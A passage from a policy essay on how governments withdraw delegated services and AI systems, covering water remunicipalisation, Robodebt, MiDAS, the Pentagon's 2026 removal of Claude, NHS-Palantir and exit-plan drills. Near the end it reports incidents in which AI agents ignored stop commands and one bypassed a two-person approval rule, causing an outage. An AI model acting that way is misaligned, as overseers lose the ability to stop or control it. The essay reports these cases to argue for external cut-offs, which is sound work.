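| Sedif (private operator) | €1.734 | €1.370 | −21.0% |
| Gennevilliers peninsula (private operator) | €1.628 | €1.324 | −18.7% |

Paris is still the cheapest of the three, but it also has natural advantages, such as a compact network and plenty of clean groundwater.

Paris's return to public water may have helped lower prices in its suburbs. CRC Île-de-France cites an investigation by French competition officials into about 50 contract renewals in 2014 and 2015. The existing operator kept the contract about 85% of the time, yet prices fell by about 26% for equivalent services. The officials thought prices probably fell because councils could now threaten to run the water themselves. If so, a few well-known returns to public control helped other councils negotiate lower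 prices without taking their own water back.

The best statistical study finds much smaller effects. *Taking Back Control of Urban Water Distribution* (Bel and Bühler, 2026) follows municipalities in Catalonia, where councils have taken back water unusually often, and compares prices in those that returned to public management with prices in those that stayed private. The comparison is fairer than most because contracts there often run for 20 to 30 years, so their expiry dates have little to do with current politics. In municipalities with more than 5,000 people, returning to public management lowered prices by 3 to 6 cents per cubic metre, from an average of €1.17. A household that uses 12 cubic metres a month would save between €4 and €9 a year.

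This result rests on only 12 returns, and the effect disappeared when Bel and Bühler included smaller places over a shorter period. One large city, Terrassa, raised its price by about 40% in 2024, some years after its return, which supporters blamed on the cost of buying water from upstream. Where a contract expired and the service stayed private, prices fell by 2 to 3 cents. Part of the benefit of a return therefore seems to come from the contract expiring, though Bel and Bühler cannot tell whether companies feared competitors or the council more.

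Researchers know even less about quality. In their later paper, Albalate and colleagues cite a study that found no loss of productivity when German cities took back energy services, but they say the field needs far more work on both costs and quality. Lower prices can also hide postponed repairs, which the city will have to pay for later. Some research on French water finds that private operators charge more but lose less water to leaks, and case studies of Paris and Berlin report lower investment in the network after the cities took their water services back.

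### Democratic control or good management?

Scholars disagree about why cities take services back. Andrew Cumbers, who leads the Public Futures project, and David McDonald see remunicipalisation as part of a wider rejection of privatisation, in which citizens reclaim control of things they all depend on. Mildred Warner and Germà Bel consider it mostly a practical response to disappointing contracts. In their view, a manager who takes a service back may later contract it out again for equally practical reasons.

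The disagreement comes partly from differences in method. Cumbers and McDonald rely on case studies, often of cities with strong citizens' movements, while Warner and Bel use large surveys and databases, which capture what most councils do but may miss the politics behind it. In the Public Futures data, cutting costs is the most common stated motive, at 26% of cases, and democratisation or public control comes third, at 16%. But when Desmaris and Van de Velde interviewed officials about public transport in French cities, political motives outweighed economic ones. Paris had both political and economic motives, but its economic studies did not clearly favour one option, and the city chose full public management mainly because it wanted to control the service.

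Since 2016 the pragmatists' case has become stronger. The number of returns rose from six in 2000 to 105 in 2016, then fell every year to eight in 2023. Albalate and colleagues conclude that remunicipalisation was "more of a hype than a trend". Late reporting may explain some of the fall, and so may timing, since many German energy contracts expired around 2010. Private operators that offer better terms at renewal also give councils less reason to leave. The decline is not evidence that councils have lost the power to take services back, just as a legislature's failure to overturn rules does not prove that it can't.

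For citizens who want equal control, their powers once a service is public again matter more than the council's reasons for taking it back. Bel i Queralt and Bühler (2025), in *Privatisation and Remunicipalisation of urban water in Catalonia*, find that progress in democratising water management was modest in both Catalonia and the rest of Spain. Terrassa went further than most by creating a citizens' water observatory, which *Recommoning Water* (2026) examines. Elsewhere, control has often passed from a company to a mayor. That is an improvement if voters can remove the mayor, but it does not give them much more say over water between elections.

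### What carries over to AI

These cities' main advantage was that suppliers could not take the essential equipment with them. When Veolia's contract ended, the pipes were still under the streets of Paris. When a ministry ends a contract for an AI system that decides benefit claims, the supplier keeps the model and usually the computers it runs on. The ministry is left with its records and rules, provided it has kept them in a form that others can use. In this respect AI is more like the remote-reading meters, which the city had but could not use without their maker.

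The other large difference is the availability of skilled staff. Many countries have laws that transfer employees along with their work, but these cannot bring back caseworkers whom software replaced years ago. Paris lost knowledge it needed even though nearly half of the distributors' staff transferred. A ministry starting with no skilled staff should expect its transition to take much longer than the average of 1.25 years.

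In other ways, decisions delegated to AI should be easier to take back. A ministry can have two AI systems decide the same claims for a month and compare the results, whereas a city can't lay a second set of pipes to try out a new water company. The ministry also has no shares to buy back unless it has let the supplier own part of the service. And AI contracts tend to be short, while a Catalan council that is unhappy with its water company after five years may have to wait another twenty for the contract to expire.

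These differences mean nobody should apply the 54% to AI, even if it were accurate. Replacing one AI system with another is probably easier than taking back a water network, but returning the work to people is probably harder.

The British railway example may be the most useful one to copy. A parliament could set up a public body with a legal duty to take over benefit claims if the AI system fails or its contract ends. This body would need to decide some claims all the time, because the railway operator's strength came from running real trains. Otherwise, like Paris in 2008, the ministry would have a good list of the risks but too few people who knew how to deal with them.

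## What happened when governments withdrew AI and automated systems

The records on water and energy services begin when a city decides to act, so they contain little evidence about whether anyone notices a failure. Governments have also stopped using software that made or guided public decisions, and records of some of those cases run from the first complaint to the end. Most of the software was much simpler than current AI.

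### Sixty-one cancelled systems

The largest collection of cases is *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), from the Data Justice Lab, a research group. It lists 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand paused or cancelled. It counts any system designed to help or replace human decisions, from software that plans school bus routes to facial recognition.

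The researchers found the cases by asking experts in each country and by searching news reports, official documents and websites, mostly in 2020. Few governments published a register of the systems they used, so there was probably no better method. But the list leaves out systems that agencies dropped quietly, and nobody can use it to work out what share of bad systems governments withdraw.

Agencies had put the system into use in only 31 of the 61 cases. Another 18 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition. Agencies dropped nine systems after a trial and three during development. Each decision is counted under every factor that contributed to it, so the figures below add up to more than 61.

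| Factor in the decision | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by an official body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
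| Other | 5 |
| The supplier withdrew the system | 3 |

Doubts about effectiveness were the most common reason for cancellation, but outsiders also played a large part once a system was in use. Critical media coverage contributed to 17 of those 31 cancellations, and 18 followed an official review or a legal challenge. In many cases the public learned that a system existed only because journalists reported on it.

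Nine of the 19 cases of legal action were bans passed by city councils, not cancellations forced by courts. Redden and colleagues count ten legal challenges. Eight had succeeded, one was still pending, and one ended when the agency dropped the system before the hearing.

After about two years, Illinois stopped using a tool that predicted harm to children. The Los Angeles police used PredPol, which predicts where crimes will happen, for about eleven years. The German state of Baden-Württemberg handled a similar policing tool better, running a trial and having outside researchers evaluate it before deciding not to adopt it. The process took four years, but the police had not yet come to depend on the software.

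In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. MiDAS falsely accused thousands of people, who then had to prove their innocence. Some went bankrupt or lost their homes. A state review later found that about 93% of some 22,000 fully automated fraud findings were wrong. The agency stopped using MiDAS for these decisions in 2015, under pressure from the federal government and a federal lawsuit. In 2017, the legislature required humans to do the fraud checks.

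Michigan could return the work to staff fairly easily because the software compared records and applied rules, and had replaced human judgement for only two years. The same is true of many systems on the list, including facial recognition, which police forces had managed without until recently. These cases are therefore poor evidence about whether a ministry whose caseworkers left long ago could find a replacement, the third link.

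Indiana had more trouble with the fourth link, the cost of withdrawing. It had hired IBM to automate applications for food stamps and health cover, and thousands of people lost benefits they needed. The contract still bound the state even though the system did not work as promised. Indiana ended it in 2009, and the two sides then fought in court for about ten years.

### Robodebt

The best-documented failure on the list is Australia's Robodebt, a scheme to recover benefits that people had supposedly received by mistake. The tax office had each person's annual earnings, but the benefits agency needed their earnings for each fortnight. The software divided the annual figure by 26, as if people had earned the same amount every fortnight.

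Suppose a woman claimed benefits from July to December, then found a job and earned A$26,000 from January to June. The Australian tax year starts in July, so the software would average her earnings over all twelve months and count A$1,000 a fortnight as income during the months she claimed benefits. She would receive a demand for money she did not owe, and would have to find old payslips to disprove the debt.

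Anyone could do this sum on a calculator, but automation changed the scale. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year. At its peak, the new system sent out about 20,000 notices a week.

The full scheme began in July 2016, and by January 2017 complaints about false debts were national news. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, nearly three years later. In that time the national ombudsman and a Senate committee investigated the scheme, and journalists and a campaign called Not My Debt collected people's stories. The problems were therefore well known, but the scheme continued because the ministers who could have ended it defended it and had already counted the expected savings in their budget.

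Australia has a tribunal that can reconsider benefit decisions cheaply, but it did not stop Robodebt either. According to *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a study of automation in Australian social services, the tribunal corrected only 0.05% of Robodebt errors, or one in 2,000. The study says this kind of review failed because the government "gamed it". From March 2017 a tribunal member ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. An appeal might have produced a public ruling against the whole scheme, but the government accepted each defeat and kept sending the same demands to everyone else.

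The government tried something similar in the courts. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in 2019, the government recalculated it as zero, which left the judge with little to decide. The same legal aid organisation supported a second claimant, Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 the government conceded in her case that it had no lawful basis for a debt calculated this way. A class action then won money for the other people affected.

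The judge who approved the class action settlement in 2021 called Robodebt a "shameful chapter" in the history of Australian social security. The government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. It refunded the roughly A$751 million it had collected and paid A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, after a public inquiry found that senior officials knew more about the scheme's legal problems than they had admitted.

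Hardly any of this resulted from withdrawing the system. Nobody's benefits depended on the software, and staff could go back to asking for payslips or bank records before they claimed a debt. S and D in the earlier calculation were close to zero, yet the government still took almost three years to stop. Even a ministry that prepares its data and suppliers perfectly could make the same mistake if ending a system would embarrass the person with the power to end it.

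Robodebt may have made later schemes easier to stop. In 2021 Australia's disability insurance agency proposed using applicants' scores on standard tests to assign each person one of 400 template budgets. Critics called this "robo-planning", and the agency shelved the plan before it took effect. Disability groups had other good reasons to object, so Robodebt probably only partly explains the agency's decision.

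### How the Pentagon removed Claude

The largest withdrawal of a modern AI system took place in the United States in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

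On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop these too. At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that already relied on it, as ExecutiveGov reported. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar military contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

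The formal designation followed in early March. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude, but required the company to keep supplying the model for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic's lawyers pointed out that the government was relying on a product it called a security risk. A defender of the government could reply that any large organisation needs an overlap when it changes suppliers, and an immediate shutdown would have been more dangerous.

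Officials said in March that replacing Claude at the Pentagon would take more than a month, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*. Scientific American explained that the process would be slow because staff had to disconnect Claude from each system separately, and any replacement had to pass strict security reviews before handling classified material. People who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong also had to learn this again for another model, because each model fails in its own way.

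The Pentagon had a head start in replacing Anthropic because it already had agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI of the same size as Anthropic's. By 1 May, nine weeks after Trump's order, it had reportedly agreed to use xAI's Grok, Google's Gemini and models from six other companies on classified systems, according to the Congressional Research Service. A supplier starting from nothing could not have been ready in time, since Anthropic's security clearance had taken 18 months. On 31 August, Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for unclassified work (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

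On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's technology, estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and said the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that all the work on Maven, Palantir's system for combining intelligence and supporting military operations, had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). His claims deserve some caution because he had a strong interest in showing that the Pentagon could do without Claude. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic and written the memorandum that justified its designation.

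The last tenth of the withdrawal took longer than he expected. On 20 October Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, more than a month after Hegseth's deadline, and that nobody had explained the delay. The whole withdrawal took nearly eight months, which is slow for software but fast for a government, given that cities took an average of 15 months to bring a service back under public management.

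### Two views of the dispute, and two rulings

The government mainly argues that elected leaders and their appointees, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other vendors who would never "hold any veto power" over it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, adds that the military cannot plan properly if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The government also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency.

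Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data on Americans. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and said it had never objected to any particular operation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

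Both sides could appeal to democratic control. If a company can forbid a use that the law allows, it has some power over policy that voters did not give it. But a legislature may not yet have considered what the technology makes possible, and in that case "all lawful uses" leaves the choice to whichever officials hold the contract.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because the government had made it under two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company, finding that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticising official policy and had denied it a chance to respond first. The government had at first argued that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery. By the time of the ruling, both sides agreed that the company had no access to the Pentagon's systems that would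 allow this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings are hard to inspect.

A week later a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist, despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation (Federal Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

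Under either ruling, a government can stop using an AI system because it dislikes the supplier's terms, so the rulings differ less about revocation than they appear to. Judge Lin wrote that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose its AI vendor. She found the additional penalties unlawful, such as the ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military.

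The penalties still matter for anyone who wants revocation to serve equal control. If Judge Lin is right, officials used a power meant to protect the public to punish a critic, which is close to what Ingham means by arbitrary power. Other suppliers may then hesitate to warn a ministry that their system is unsuitable for some task. If the appeals court is right, the same power protected the military from a supplier that might have failed it. A contract could let the government leave for any reason but require evidence and a hearing before it bans a company from other work.

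### The supplier left and the AI stayed

Michael said that troops using Maven much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, and found Grok faster than either. He also admitted that, regardless of the dispute, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, because any supplier might fall behind. The Pentagon now uses several models, so it can probably drop a supplier more quickly next time.

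But no decision or task went back to people. Claude had mostly summarised information for staff, who were still supposed to make the decisions, and other models took over Claude's work. If anything, some offices came to depend more on AI during the withdrawal. One official told Vincent that staff could not submit work unless they had put it through AI at least once, partly so that they would learn to use it.

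Another official, who was less impressed with the Pentagon's portal, paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Much of that gap came from the portal's restrictions on building agents and connecting AI to email, and not necessarily from its models. Still, people can want a product back after a government withdraws it.

The Pentagon's success is therefore weak evidence that it could stop using AI. The reason for the withdrawal applied only to Anthropic, and several rivals were willing to accept the terms that Anthropic had refused. If researchers had found a flaw in every leading model, the Pentagon would have had no alternative to switch to. It would have needed analysts to read and summarise the same intelligence without AI, and the withdrawal of Claude did not show whether it had enough of them.

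### The NHS stays with Palantir

England's National Health Service has so far kept a supplier that it had a clear right to leave. In November 2023 it chose a group led by Palantir to provide the Federated Data Platform, which combines hospitals' information on waiting lists, operating theatres and beds. The contract is worth up to £330 million over seven years, with an option to end it in March 2027. Palantir's work for the NHS began in 2020 with a pandemic data project, for which it charged £1.

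The platform mostly gives staff information, so using it is closer to taking advice than to delegating decisions. But thousands of people plan their work around it, and the government faced much the same choice as it would with an AI system that decided cases.

Two committees opposed extending Palantir's contract. In November 2026 the government decided to stay with Palantir until 2029 and then hold a new competition. This was a compromise, since Palantir will get the full seven years only if it wins again.

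The government argues that the platform works, and NHS England credits it with helping hospitals carry out more operations and send patients home sooner. Changing supplier in 2027 could have disrupted those hospitals while they were still trying to cut long waiting lists. NHS England also says that the health service controls the data and that Palantir may use it only on the NHS's instructions.

Some critics, including the British Medical Association (the doctors' union), object to Palantir itself. They point to its work for the American military and immigration authorities, and fear patients will trust the NHS less with their records. Others doubt that the platform is better than what some hospitals already had, or worry that leaving it will become harder as more hospitals build their routines around it.

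Better evidence could settle only some of this disagreement. If the platform shortened waiting times, people who doubted its performance might change their minds, but people who think Palantir should not handle patients' records would still want the contract to end. Voters are entitled to end a contract for that reason. The Pentagon also ended one for reasons that had little to do with how well Claude worked.

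The government decided to stay with the current supplier before seeing the independent evaluation, which is due in 2029. The evaluation may also come too late for the next decision. The first competition took most of 2023, and hospitals then needed time to move. If a new supplier is to take over in 2029, the NHS will have to write its requirements and compare bids well before then. The evaluators could still help if they published interim results in 2027.

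Outsiders can't easily tell whether the NHS could have left in March 2027. Ministers may have had a usable break clause and chosen to stay, which is a good use of the power. Or they may have stayed because no alternative would have been ready. The plan to hold a competition only after two more years makes the second explanation more likely, but it doesn't rule out the first. A government could show which explanation applies by publishing, before each break date, how long a move would take and what it would cost.

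### Where the links held and where they broke

| Link | Michigan's MiDAS | Robodebt | The Pentagon and Claude | The NHS and Palantir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the failure | Held, after thousands of false accusations | Held within months | Hardly tested, because the dispute was about terms | Weak, since the independent evaluation is due in 2029 |
| A body decides to act | Held, under outside pressure | Broke for nearly three years | Held within days | Two committees objected, but the government stayed |
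| A replacement exists | Held: staff did the checks | Held: staff could ask for payslips | Weak at first, then held: other AI models | Probably weak before a new competition |
| The cost is bearable | Held | Held | Held, for a very large buyer | Unclear |
| The withdrawal takes effect | Held | Held, though repayment took years | Held, about a month late | Not reached |

The second link varies most. Hegseth and Trump took three days from their ultimatum to end the use of a product that staff mostly praised, while Australian ministers took almost three years to end a scheme that was sending false debt notices to hundreds of thousands of people. The difference is probably in how each decision affected the people making it. Trump could present his order as standing up to a defiant company. The Australian ministers would have had to admit that their own scheme was unlawful, repay the money and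 find the missing savings elsewhere.

Governments may therefore be quicker to withdraw a system when its supplier defies them than when it harms citizens. Two prominent cases cannot establish this, but Michigan fits the pattern, and so does the large part that journalists, campaigners and courts played in the 61 listed cases. This pattern suggests that the ministry that bought a system should not be the only body with the right to trigger its revocation. A court might have ended Robodebt in 2017 if one claimant's victory had applied to everyone with the same kind of debt.

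Having a replacement mattered less in the older cases because the work was simple and staff had done it recently. It mattered more for the Pentagon, which used money and existing contracts to get one. Few public bodies are in that position, since a housing ministry, for example, is unlikely to have four AI companies under contract.

None of these governments had to return complex work to people after years in which AI had done nearly all of it. Michigan and Australia returned work to people, but the software they withdrew was simple and had run for only a few years. The Pentagon replaced capable AI with other capable AI.

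The timings do help with planning. Take the earlier example of an update that makes a housing benefit system wrongly refuse 80 extra people a month. If ministers took about 34 months to act, as Australia's did, about 2,700 people would lose money they were owed before anyone began to replace the system. If the ministry then moved as fast as the Pentagon and replaced it in about eight months, another 640 people would lose money. A ministry that could halve only one of these delays should choose the first, because that would spare more people.

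## Writing, rehearsing and auditing an exit plan

A government can shorten both delays by deciding in advance what evidence will make it act and who will take over the work. An exit plan records those decisions. Banks and insurers have the most practice at writing one, because their supervisors worry that the failure of a single supplier could cut people off from their money.

### What financial firms must plan

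The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers financial firms that buy computing services. If a service supports a critical function, the firm must write an exit plan, test it and review it periodically. The firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or giving clients a worse service. It must also identify an alternative, either another supplier or its own staff, and plan how to transfer the data.

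DORA also requires that a firm be able to terminate the contract if the supplier commits a serious breach, if the supplier's security proves weak, or if the arrangement stops the authorities from supervising the firm. The supplier must return the firm's data in an accessible format, even if the supplier goes bankrupt, and keep the service running for a transition period that suits the service's complexity.

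The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, distinguishes a planned exit from a "stressed" one, such as when a supplier becomes insolvent. It expects firms to start planning for both before they sign the contract. They should estimate the cost, staff and time involved, choose indicators that could trigger an exit, and define success in measurable terms. They should decide who signs off the plan and who can activate it.

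In 2019 the PRA reviewed insurers' plans for the failure of companies that administer their policies. Good practice included naming the people responsible, securing a right to take over the contractor's employees, and working out where any extra staff would sit. Some insurers that shared a contractor proposed to act together if it failed. Ministries that rent the same AI model could also plan to act together, since they would otherwise compete for the same replacement.

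### What supervisors found

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's largest banks and collects data on how easily they could leave their suppliers. The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports that 82% of the critical functions banks had outsourced were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. Of these, 95% were also difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. Banks therefore had no easy alternative to their current supplier for about 78% of their outsourced critical functions. The figures describe the end of 2023, before DORA applied, but banks had been expected to have exit strategies under European guidelines since 2019.

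In March, the ECB (2026) reported that some banks were still behind on renegotiating contracts and planning for disruption. According to KPMG's *OSIs update for 2026*, inspectors in several countries now look more closely at whether banks' arrangements, including their exit strategies, work in practice. In November, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported deficiencies at 92% of lenders. That figure covers computer systems and security generally, so the share of exit plans that would fail could be much lower.

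The ECB learned more about banks' readiness by running a test itself. In 2024 it examined how they would respond to a successful cyberattack and found "room for improvement", including in how they would keep operating, according to Reuters' *ECB's cyber security test shows 'room for improvement' for banks* (2024).

### Living wills

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress required large banks to write "living wills", which describe how each bank could go through an orderly bankruptcy. Regulators publish parts of these plans, as the Federal Reserve (2025) did for 64 banks in August 2025. In 2016, regulators rejected the plans of five of the largest American banks as not credible. They later found weaknesses in how four banks planned to unwind their derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets). The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters*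 (2026) reports that all four have fixed these weaknesses and that regulators found no shortcomings in any of the 64 plans.

Repeated reviews therefore seem to have improved the plans. But none of the eight largest American banks has failed since writing its plan, so nobody knows whether the plans would work.

When Credit Suisse was close to collapse in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a plan for winding it up, but they arranged for its rival UBS to buy it instead. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that using the plan would have been legal but would have done considerable economic damage. People may be unwilling to try a plan for the first time in a crisis. Although a government can't rehearse a large bank's failure with real customers, it can rehearse its exit from an AI system by taking the system out of one district for a month.

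### Whether practice preserves ability

Aviation has the longest experience of practising without automation. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allow. American airline pilots must also practise flying departures and arrivals by hand in a simulator.

A 2014 experiment by Stephen Casner and colleagues suggests what such practice should cover. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied the level of automation. The pilots could still handle the controls mostly well, even if they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. A caseworker might likewise remember how to fill in an award but no longer notice that a payslip is missing. A drill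 should therefore include incomplete claims for caseworkers to decide without an AI summary.

The clearest evidence that drills preserve ability comes from resuscitation. In a 2019 trial, Anderson, Sebaldt, Lin and Cheng randomly assigned nurses to practise every one, three, six or twelve months. After a year, 58% of those who practised monthly performed excellent resuscitation, compared with 26%, 21% and 15% of those who practised every three, six and twelve months. Only 26 nurses completed the monthly schedule, against 46 to 48 in each of the other groups, so the monthly result may be inflated because the most motivated nurses stayed. Resuscitation is also a short physical routine, unlike deciding benefit claims. The trial still gives a ministry reason to doubt that one drill a year would keep people competent. Staff need regular casework to keep their skills, and drills can then be used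 to test whether the handover works.

The Netherlands carried out a real withdrawal when it went back from voting machines to paper ballots. By 2006 most Dutch voters used the machines. That October, campaigners showed on television that they could tamper with a common model after a few minutes' access. Three weeks before the November election, the government banned a different model because its radio signals could reveal people's votes. Amsterdam, which had used that model, voted on paper. By the European election of 2009 the whole country did. Counting paper ballots took more time and people, but polling staff could learn the procedure quickly. A ministry can expect to return to manual work this fast only if that work is just as easy to learn.

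### Six steps for a public delegation

A ministry that has AI decide 12,000 housing benefit claims a month could adapt the financial rules as follows.

1. List everything the system decides. This includes less obvious decisions, such as which claims go to fraud investigators, and every other government system that uses its outputs.
2. Name the fallback. The plan should identify the office that takes over, the person in charge and the order in which staff handle claims. It needs a planned version that takes months and an emergency version for a supplier that fails overnight. In an emergency, the ministry might keep paying existing awards while caseworkers start with new claimants who face eviction.
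3. Hold the data and records. Each month the ministry copies claims, reasons for decisions and the system's instructions to computers that the supplier does not run. To test the copy, caseworkers try to decide 200 pending claims using nothing else.
4. Set triggers in advance. These could include a high error rate, an unannounced change of model, a failed drill or a supplier's refusal to let evaluators in. The law should say what each one sets off, such as a parliamentary vote within 30 days.
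5. Run a timed partial withdrawal. The ministry cuts the system off from one district's claims, and caseworkers decide them for four weeks. It measures how long the system's decisions keep taking effect, how long claimants wait and what the drill costs, against pass marks chosen beforehand.
6. Publish the result. The report should include what went wrong and a date for fixing it, but leave out details that would help an attacker.

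Triggers based on error rates need care because samples vary by chance. Suppose reviewers check 400 decisions a month, the true error rate is 10%, and the trigger is a measured rate above 13%. Chance alone would set it off about one month in 45, so a false alarm within three years is more likely than not. If the trigger requires two such months in a row, that risk falls below 2%. But if the true rate jumped to 15%, the first two months would fail to set it off about one time in four. A sensible compromise is to check a larger sample after one high month, and to send a tenth of claims to caseworkers automatically after two in a row. Ministers who want to protect a failing scheme, as Australia's did with Robodebt, would then have to intervene publicly to stop the handover.

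### Who should run the drill

A supplier that ran its own removal drill could choose a quiet week and have its engineers fix every problem before anyone recorded it. The ministry also has reason to want a good result. DORA addresses this conflict in tests where specialists attack a firm's systems to find weaknesses. The largest banks may use only external testers, and other firms that use their own staff must use external ones for every third test. DORA has no such rule for exit plans, but Jones Day's *New ECB Guide on Outsourcing Cloud Services to Cloud Service Providers* (2025) advises banks to have independent experts verify that their exit strategies are feasible.

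When a public body has delegated decisions to AI, parliament's independent evaluator could choose the district, date and pass marks for a drill, and tell the supplier only when it begins. The fallback office would do the district's work during the drill. The minister could stop the drill to protect claimants but would have to give reasons. The contract should require the supplier to cooperate and to keep serving the other districts.

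The AI system should not control any part of the drill either. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 695 publicly reported incidents. In 42 of them, an attempt to stop the system or hand over to a person failed to restore human control. In one, an AI agent kept deleting a researcher's emails after she sent stop commands from her phone, and she had to get to her computer to end the process. In another case, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a service offline for about 13 hours. These reports can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody publishes successful stops.

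Wang and colleagues found that people who regained control usually did so from outside the interface they used to give instructions. The ministry should therefore build the cut-off into its own payment software, which would reject any decision from the AI system after a set time. The system should not hold passwords that could restore its access, choose the claims for the drill or write the report on it. These precautions make sense even if the AI doesn't tend to resist removal, because a password assigned by mistake can do the same damage.

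The researchers also found that users often had no option between letting a system run and shutting it down completely. A ministry needs steps in between, such as the partial overrides described earlier or a rule that an official must approve every refusal. These steps are easier to rehearse than a full shutdown, and a minister may be more willing to use them.

### An audit of an invented benefits system

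Suppose auditors want to estimate the probability that the ministry would take all claims away from its AI system within a year of a harmful model update. For each of the five links, they estimate the probability that it holds, assuming the earlier ones have held.

| Link | What the auditors find | Score | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the failure | Reviewers spot 16 of 20 faults that the auditors planted in test claims. | 0.8 | 80% |
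| A body decides to act | Ministers acted promptly on seven of the last ten serious warnings. | 0.7 | 56% |
| A replacement exists | Caseworkers have taken over one district but never several at once. | 0.6 | 34% |
| The cost is bearable | The ministry has no reserve and would need the finance ministry's consent. | 0.5 | 17% |
| The withdrawal takes effect | Three of ten offices still used the system's scores a week after a drill. | 0.7 | 12% |

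No single score looks disastrous, but the ministry has only about a 12% chance of completing the revocation. Raising a link's score from p to p′ multiplies that chance by p′/p. The auditors can therefore compare possible repairs, using invented costs:

| Repair | Change in score | Yearly cost | New overall chance | Points gained per £1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a cut-off into the payment software and test it | 0.7 to 0.9 | £0.3m | 15.1% | 11.2 |
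| Let the audit office or a quarter of members force a decision | 0.7 to 0.85 | £0.4m | 14.3% | 6.3 |
| Have reviewers check more claims | 0.8 to 0.9 | £0.5m | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Prepare data and contracts for a move, and build a reserve | 0.5 to 0.8 | £5m | 18.8% | 1.4 |
| Train more caseworkers and keep them in practice | 0.6 to 0.9 | £8m | 17.6% | 0.7 |

The plan is weakest on cost, and repairing that raises the overall chance of success most, but repairing the cut-off helps about eight times as much per pound. The ministry should start with the three cheap repairs, which together cost £1.2 million a year and raise the chance to about 21%. It should then make the other two, because it would still fail about four times in five. All five repairs cost £14.2 million and raise the chance to about 50%.

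These scores are judgements, and multiplying them can make them look more exact than they are. If every score is 0.1 too high, the true chance is 5%, and if every score is 0.1 too low, it is 24%. Even the first score, which comes from a count, is uncertain, because reviewers who spot 16 of 20 faults might have a true success rate from about 56% to 94%. The ranking of repairs can also change: if the auditors had scored the last link at 0.85, the cut-off would fall from first place to third.

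Two teams should therefore score the system separately and publish their reasons. If their scores differed widely, parliament would know where it needs better evidence. The scenario should also stay the same from year to year, or the ministry could improve its result by choosing an easier one.

### Harm to claimants

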